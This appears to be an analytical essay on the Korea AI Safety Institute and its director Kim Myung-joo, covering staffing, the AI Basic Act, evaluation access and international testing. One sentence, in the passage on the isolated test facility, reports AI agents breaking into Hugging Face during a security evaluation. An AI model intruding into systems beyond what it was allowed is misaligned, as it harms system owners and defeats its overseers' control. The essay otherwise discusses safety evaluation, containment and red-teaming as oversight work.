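In 2026 Kim put more weight on what happens after AI systems are released. Kim argued that a state that moves its people into an AI society must give them somewhere to take their problems, a view that follows from the concern with bystanders. The institute plans to open an AI safety portal, in early 2027 at the earliest, that would give people who report a problem the information they need or refer them to the responsible agency.

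On 12 November 2026 the ministry and the institute launched the "AI safety keepers" (AI 안전 지킴이), a group of 80 people who report faults and dangerous incidents. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its evaluations and research, and passes them on to the companies concerned.

Eighty attentive users may well find failures that no test designer thought of, particularly in Korean. They cannot show how common a failure is, because they are few and are deliberately looking for failures. Checking their reports will also take time, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently next time. The portal's weakness is that it will depend on other agencies to act. The map of Korean AI risks, which assigns each kind of harm to a ministry, could help if the ministries accept their assignments.

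Kim has also asked the government for an isolated test facility that Korean companies could share. The institute would supply the computers and evaluation tools, and a barrier between the facility and outside networks would keep an accident from spreading. The request is reasonable, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The facility would be less useful for closed foreign models. These normally run on their developers' own servers, so a developer would have to hand over a copy for isolated testing.

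### The Korean safety report

The institute also uses its publications for broader education. In March 2026 it released an official Korean version of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. Its own experts translated the report and added some Korean examples of law and technology from consortium members. Korea AISI acknowledged in its release notice (2026) that the British institute had already published the 2026 edition. A delay of more than a year takes away much of a report's value to policymakers because the field changes so quickly.

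In May 2026, Kim announced a Korean version of that year's International AI Safety Report at an event in Seoul hosted by the British embassy. It was to include 26 Korean cases on technical safeguards, risk management, misuse and reducing hallucinations, according to KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026). The cases could make it more than a translation, especially if they include failures as well as good practice.

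The institute also issues a quarterly forecast. Korea AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026) introduces the third, for which analysts mapped how keywords occurred together in news reports from November 2025 to January 2026. "Regulation" was the most central term, and the institute concluded that AI safety was moving from voluntary promises to formal public responsibility. This method is better for tracking news coverage than for predicting government action.

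### An evaluator between the United States and China

Kim's international aims began with the ten-member network of safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At the institute's opening in 2024, Kim spoke of agreements with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan to exchange technology, staff and policies. The joint tests are the clearest result of this cooperation so far.

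By September 2026 Kim had a much larger role in mind for South Korea. The United States and China had begun to discuss AI safety, and Washington had proposed that each country notify the other of serious AI accidents, but neither is likely to let the other inspect its most important models. *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (2026), by the reporter Kim Dong-won, reports the director's view that South Korea would be willing to inspect these models if the two countries came to need a third to do it. He cautioned that this was getting ahead of events and was still a hope, and that South Korea would first need both frontier AI technology and the ability to evaluate it. In August he had told the British side, which coordinates the network's evaluation work, that South Korea would gladly join a system in which the national institutes evaluate models together.

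Kim also thought that AI might eventually come under international controls similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check that these states are not diverting nuclear material. The main weakness of the comparison is that the treaty does not subject the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers to such inspections, whereas the third-country evaluator in Kim's proposal would have to examine the two leading AI powers. Another is that inspectors can measure and seal nuclear material, but a developer can copy an AI model in secret or alter it after the test.

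Another difficulty is that China might not regard South Korea as neutral, because it is a military ally of the United States. Meeting Kim's condition that the country have its own frontier technology would help its evaluators understand what they are testing, but it would also make South Korea a competitor of the companies they inspect. Joint evaluation by several institutes, which Kim discussed with Britain, would ease both problems.

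### Staff, computers and money

A very small team has to divide its time among all these plans. When the institute opened, it had eight people on loan from ETRI. It planned to have 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually, according to Asia Economy. In September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee, released figures from the ministry and the institute showing that the institute's evaluation office had seven people. Six tested models and one worked on law and norms. The office is only part of the institute, so its headcount does not show whether the institute reached 30 people.

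Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, sets Lee's figures beside those for other countries:

| Country | Staff in September 2026 | Planned staff | Budget (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | About 30 in the whole institute (2024 plan) | 8.9 billion |
| Britain | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | Not given | About 121.6 billion |
| United States | 34 | 80 | About 23.2 billion |
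| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, later about 200 | More than 80 billion |

The staff figures are not strictly comparable, because the South Korean one covers only people who test models. The gap is clearer in the budgets, with Britain spending nearly fourteen times as much as South Korea and the United States more than two and a half times as much as South Korea.

The institute has five servers with GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and rents two of them from a private cloud company. Lee's office considers this too little to test trillion-parameter models properly. At one byte per parameter, such a model would take up about a terabyte of memory, more than the 640 gigabytes in a common type of server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. A single copy would therefore need two such servers, and evaluators have to run a model many times. The shortage is less serious for closed models, which the institute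 can test over the internet, as it did with Singapore. Britain's institute has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion.

### The case for independence

Lee wants the National Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act so that the institute becomes legally independent of ETRI, with its own budget and control over hiring. Lee argues that being an ETRI affiliate makes it hard for the institute to recruit specialists and evaluate independently. The argument about recruitment is persuasive, since British evaluators reportedly earned up to 200 million won a year in 2024 and an institute that cannot set its own terms of employment will struggle to compete for them.

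Kim's published response did not address independence. Kim told ZDNet Korea that Britain leads the world in evaluation technology and that South Korea is strengthening its own abilities to catch up. The joint tests with Singapore show real effort, and the Korean researchers built their test system on Inspect, the British institute's software. But with six people doing the testing, better methods will not close a gap this large.

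Britain's example is also a reason not to rely too much on legal independence. Its institute belongs to a government department, and its advantages are money, technical staff and developers willing to hand over unreleased models. Kim Dong-won's *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국…한국도 국제무대 나설 수 있을까* (2026) reports that Lee was still calling for the amendment in mid-October 2026. On 19 November, the shared test facility was still only a request. Separation from ETRI would not necessarily loosen the institute's ties to the science ministry, which also runs the foundation model project whose models the institute evaluates.

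## Kim's view of regulation and industry

Kim has described the institute as a partner of industry since the day it opened. Kim told reporters that day that it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and that Korean AI companies would meet no obstacles when they went abroad, according to Asia Economy. In November 2026, Kim told ZDNet Korea that the institute neither permits nor stops releases. It assesses risks and supplies evidence that companies and the government use to decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous function.

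If the institute finds that a Korean model will guide a beginner through an attack on a bank, it can tell the developer, who may fix the fault, and the science ministry, which has its own legal powers. It cannot delay the model's release in the meantime. Kim named no test result that would require the developer or the ministry to act, so a developer with a launch date to meet could treat a bad report as only advice.

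In January 2025 Kim promised to act as a "sherpa", or mountain guide, for companies that face barriers to foreign markets. Korea AISI also calls itself a sherpa, but its website describes a guide for the public, one that deals with risks in advance so that people can use AI with confidence. The interests of companies and the public often align, since neither gains from a product that fails. When they diverge because a repair would delay a launch, the institute can only advise.

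### The AI Basic Act

Kim's position depends on a law that lets others act on the institute's evidence. South Korea had no such law on the day the institute opened, and Kim hoped then that the National Assembly would pass the AI Basic Act and that it would be compatible with the EU AI Act. The Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026, according to CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026).

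IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* groups the law's duties into three sets. The details below come from Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) and Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026).

| Duties | Systems | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Generative and high-impact AI | Label products and services clearly |
| Safety | High-performance AI, trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) | Take the safety measures set out in the Act |
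| High-impact AI | AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare and nuclear safety | Explain results, plan for the protection of users, provide human supervision, document safety measures |

The law thus classifies AI as high-performance by the scale of its training and as high-impact by its use. A small model that reads X-rays would probably be only high-impact. A very large general-purpose model that helps diagnose patients could be both, and Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that it would then have to meet both sets of requirements.

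Korea AISI credits Kim with significant contributions to the legislation "in various capacities", but does not link Kim to any particular provision. In January 2025 Kim said that the next tasks were to set criteria for high-impact and "advanced" AI (the high-performance class) and to develop guidelines for companies. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* reports that five guidelines now accompany the Enforcement Decree, which fills in the details of the Act.

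These have not settled the matter for companies. Cho Byeo-ri (2026) reported in the Electronic Times that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries about the Act by late September 2026, 212 of them about transparency. Companies were also still unsure which systems count as high-impact. This is a poor result for Kim, who had promised to guide them, although the ministry shares responsibility.

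Enforcement has been light so far. According to Park (2026), the ministry deferred fines, which go up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), for one year. According to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*, the deferral ends on 22 January 2027, but the ministry can already investigate companies, order corrections and suspend a service that it considers a safety threat. These powers matter more to Kim's position than the fines, because the ministry could use them to act on a bad test result.

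Amendments to the Act, in force since 21 July 2026, cover support for people who have difficulty using AI and priority consideration of AI products by public bodies, Edaily reported. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (Ahn Se-jun, 2026) describes nine more amendment bills that members of the National Assembly introduced between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would make operators set an AI agent's permissions in advance, which is close to what Kim Myung-joo recommends. Another, from Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party, would have developers label AI output in a form machines can read and service companies label it in a form users can see. Kim Myung-joo used the same division between developer and supplier in Seoul PACT.

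Business wants changes in the other direction. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 revisions and objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as a service for customers, according to the Busan Ilbo. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates the government's AI policy, decided to revise the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. But defence and national security, which the Act does not cover, will get separate legislation, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

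### Testing as help for exporters

Kim's case for cooperation starts from the premise that safety testing removes barriers to export. Jung Hyun-jung reported that participants at an Electronic Times round table in October 2026 made a similar argument, that South Korea should use safety and trust as a selling point abroad and stop treating them only as a matter of compliance. One participant, the head of Selectstar, had a commercial interest in this view because the company sells AI evaluations.

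A test helps an exporter only if the foreign customer or authority can see the result. In January 2025, however, the institute planned to keep its evaluation results confidential, according to Asia Economy. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to submit a model, because a poor score will not reach their customers, and it avoids publishing weaknesses that can help attackers. Kim also pointed out that institutions use different criteria and tools, which makes their scores hard to compare.

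The institute's later practice has been mixed. The ministry published favourable results for Kakao's Kanana, while the joint study with Singapore published detailed scores but withheld the names of the models. Anonymous scores are useful for research, but a foreign hospital can't use them to judge a product it is thinking of buying. The institute could instead give a full report in confidence to the company and to foreign authorities. But if companies can choose which results to pass on, buyers will mostly see the good ones.

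The second premise is that recognition abroad would spare companies from repeating similar tests in each country. Kim told ZDNet Korea that Korean evaluations should not add another burden for companies and that the institute would align its criteria and methods with those of other major countries.

Kim's argument that a good score in English does not show that a model is safe in Korean makes it harder for countries to recognize each other's evaluations. By the same reasoning, a Korean score would not show that the model is safe in German. Countries could still share the parts of an evaluation that depend less on language, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, and repeat the rest locally. That would save companies some work, but much less than full recognition would.

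The laws differ as well. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold for high-performance AI. A Korean model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have extra duties in Europe but fall below the Korean threshold. For certain high-risk systems, the EU law requires an outside body to check that the product conforms. Under Article 39, a body from outside the EU can do this only if its country has an agreement with the EU. The institute can do technical work to prepare for such an agreement, but it cannot conclude one.

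Recognition would also have to be mutual, because the United States would have little reason to accept Korean results if South Korea made American companies repeat their assessments. The US government's guide *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to assess their compliance with the Korean law before they launch a product in South Korea.

South Korea may have limited influence over the common standards too. Kim Dong-won reported in September 2026 that companies that build frontier models were increasingly shaping evaluation methods and safety standards. OpenAI proposed that month that the network of safety institutes, including the Korean one, share results and develop common criteria. In Kim Dong-won's article, Jeon Jong-hong, a standards researcher at ETRI, objected that a document does not become a standard just because OpenAI or Anthropic calls it one, and Park Ji-hwan,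 who runs the company ThinkforBL, suggested that South Korea could gain influence by trying out standards in real workplaces. Park argued that doctors settled on blood-pressure limits after long clinical experience, and that AI standards need the same kind of evidence. Testing standards in workplaces is a more realistic route for a small institute than competing with the largest laboratories on theory.

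### Sharing the work with specialist companies

Kim's third premise is that the institute can leave part of the work to specialist firms and help them reach an international standard. A market for this work has begun to form. Jung Hyun-jung (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, describes Selectstar's tailored evaluations of services that companies already use, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

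A private evaluator usually depends on the company it evaluates for its fee and next contract, so someone has to check the evaluators. The institute is the obvious candidate. But if it also has to help the evaluators succeed abroad, it will be reluctant to announce that one of them does bad work.

The institute has a similar problem with developers. It examined Kakao's model, Kakao belongs to its consortium, and Kim has promised to help such companies enter foreign markets. None of this shows that the institute softened a result. Foreign authorities may still want more separation between advice and evaluation, and the EU AI Act bars the outside bodies that check high-risk systems from consultancy work that could compromise their independence. The institute could assign advice and evaluation to separate teams under different managers, and publish its criteria before it tests a model. With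 only six technical evaluators, it would find it difficult to divide the work this way at present.

### Access to models

All three premises depend on the institute being able to examine the models. Kim said that gaining access to models before release remained an unsolved task, and that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate them. Kim proposes improving the institute's skills while securing access through diplomacy and legal or institutional arrangements.

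Diplomacy has a precedent in the agreements that, according to Kim Dong-won, Microsoft signed in May 2026 with the American and British evaluation bodies to study the dangerous capabilities and safeguards of its frontier models. Microsoft's vice-chair, Brad Smith, later named Britain as a suitable country to lead on international safety standards, because it has a body that can test advanced models itself and is close to the US government. South Korea is a large market and an American ally, but it has less testing experience to offer in return. Evaluators gain skill by having access to models, which developers give to those who are already skilled, so a latecomer starts at a disadvantage. Joint evaluations with Britain would be one way for South Korea to gain experience.

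Legislation would be more direct. One of the summer's bills, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, would allow the state to designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Ahn Se-jun's summary of the bill mentions no compulsory tests, but such a power could be a legal basis for them. Korean developers would have to comply. A foreign developer might launch later in South Korea, or not at all, and the institute would then have protected Korean users from a model but left them unable to use it.

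Compulsory access would also change the institute's relationship with industry. If a company could not release a model until the institute had examined it, the institute would have some power over the launch, even if a minister signed the decision. A fixed time limit for each evaluation would reduce that power. Kim has not said publicly how far the law should go, and this is probably the least settled part of the cooperative position.

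### Accidents abroad

Kim has proposed reporting procedures for accidents abroad that harm Korean users. They have the same aim of obtaining information that a company would otherwise keep to itself, above all an agent's logs. They would also allow the Korean side to investigate.

The AI Basic Act is a possible starting point because it requires some foreign providers to appoint a representative in South Korea. The ministry could make that representative responsible for reporting, and the institute could analyse the logs. But the company usually learns of the accident first and has to judge whether it affected anyone in South Korea. Requiring the company to report suspected harm within a fixed number of days would leave less room for delay than requiring a report only after it has finished its own inquiry.

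The proposal, as reported, covers harm to Korean users. Kim's larger warning is about people who have never used AI, who would also need this protection. If a foreign company's agent opened confidential files at a Korean hospital, the main victims would be patients who had never used the agent.

### The dispute over slowing development

In September 2026 the question of release became part of a wider argument about whether companies should slow AI development. The Electronic Times' *[ET시론]AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026) traces this argument to "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The National AI Strategy Committee held a seminar on the subject on 1 October and rejected a slowdown for South Korea. It instead proposed "responsibility for speed" (속도 책임론), which means continuing to develop frontier AI while building the means to evaluate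 and control it, according to Kim Dong-won.

The main argument at the seminar was that South Korea would lose by slowing down alone. Kim Sung-hoon, who heads the Korean model developer Upstage, said that this would make the gap with the big foreign companies permanent and deepen dependence on them. As Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reported for iNews24, he wanted South Korea to first acquire AI that can improve itself, and then consider safeguards and a slower pace. The point about dependence is serious, but the proposed order is dangerous because self-improving AI is one of the technologies that people would most need to control from the start. The argument also applies only to slowing down alone, so it doesn't settle whether South Korea should join an agreement among the leading countries.

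Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued that existing categories, such as high-impact AI and AI defined by computing power, are inadequate for managing frontier models, whose abilities are broad and hard to predict. For example, a developer could find a more efficient training method and produce a dangerous model below the 10²⁶ computing threshold. Testing the model's abilities would catch this, which is a good argument for giving Kim's evaluations more weight in the law.

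Kim took part in the discussion, but the published reports do not quote Kim. The fullest account of Kim's position is in the ZDNet Korea interview seven weeks later, where Kim said that one has to check whether safety systems match the speed of development, then use the evaluation results to decide on release and on limits. This is close to the committee's line, but it usefully adds a response if safety work falls behind, which "responsibility for speed" does not explain. Under Kim's version, the government or the company can delay a release or switch off a function. It does less to address risks during development, when a model may already be running inside the company, and these risks are part of the case for slowing down.

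Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs what appears to be the same international AI ethics association that Kim has led as president, wants stronger oversight. Jeon spoke to Pressian on 1 December 2026, after a scandal over AI cheating in the university entrance exam. In the interview, Park Sang-hyuk's *"한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해…안전 고민하는 컨트롤타워 세워야"* (2026), Jeon accuses the government of treating regulation as an obstacle to industry and says the penalties in the AI Basic Act are very light compared with those in the EU. Jeon proposes a national AI ethics committee under the prime minister's office to direct policy.

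Jeon's view is still closer to Kim's than the headline suggests. Jeon would begin with voluntary guidelines, use the law against crimes and harms that guidelines cannot prevent, and treat the combination of ethics and technology as a national strength. Both complain that the authorities reacted too late to cheating with smart glasses. Kim said that targeting each device only once it is known means acting after the damage is done, and Jeon noted that the authorities produced real measures only a week before the exam.

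Kim and Jeon differ mainly over who should have authority. Jeon's committee would stand above individual ministries, while Kim's institute belongs to a laboratory under a ministry that also promotes the industry. Kim did not ask for heavier penalties in the November interview. Jeon's claim that South Korea has practically no AI regulation is overstated, because the Act already imposes duties on companies, but the comparison of penalties is sound. The highest fines under the EU AI Act are 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, while a fine of 30 million won would barely affect a large company.

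### The forecast about American policy

In January 2025, days before Donald Trump returned to office, Kim said the United States might strengthen safety measures if they served an America-first strategy, despite its slogan of deregulation. US policy moved in the opposite direction in the first months, beginning on Trump's first day in office, when he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety.

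Events in 2026 fit the forecast better. The government's evaluation body signed the testing agreement with Microsoft in May. In June the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, within 72 hours of the models' release, according to Choi Eun-su (2026), in *[최은수의 AI와 뉴비즈] 〈44〉국가 안보가 된 AI, 통제와 혁신의 기로에 서다*. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States. The U.S. government made its proposal to China on accident notification in September.

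Kim was therefore largely right, and for the right reason, though the forecast was hedged with "might" and "if it benefits the country." The June order complicates Kim's own plans, because a measure that protects the United States can shut out its allies. While such an order is in force, Korean evaluators cannot test the model even if its developer wants them to, so Kim has to deal with the American government as well as the companies.

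A month later, it was unclear whether the network of safety institutes would survive the change of government in Washington. Kim expected the uncertainty to last a few more months but thought the network was in less danger than it appeared, as Yoo (2025) reported in *AI safety institute network not endangered, despite uncertainty, South Korean official says*. The network has survived under a new name that does not include "safety".
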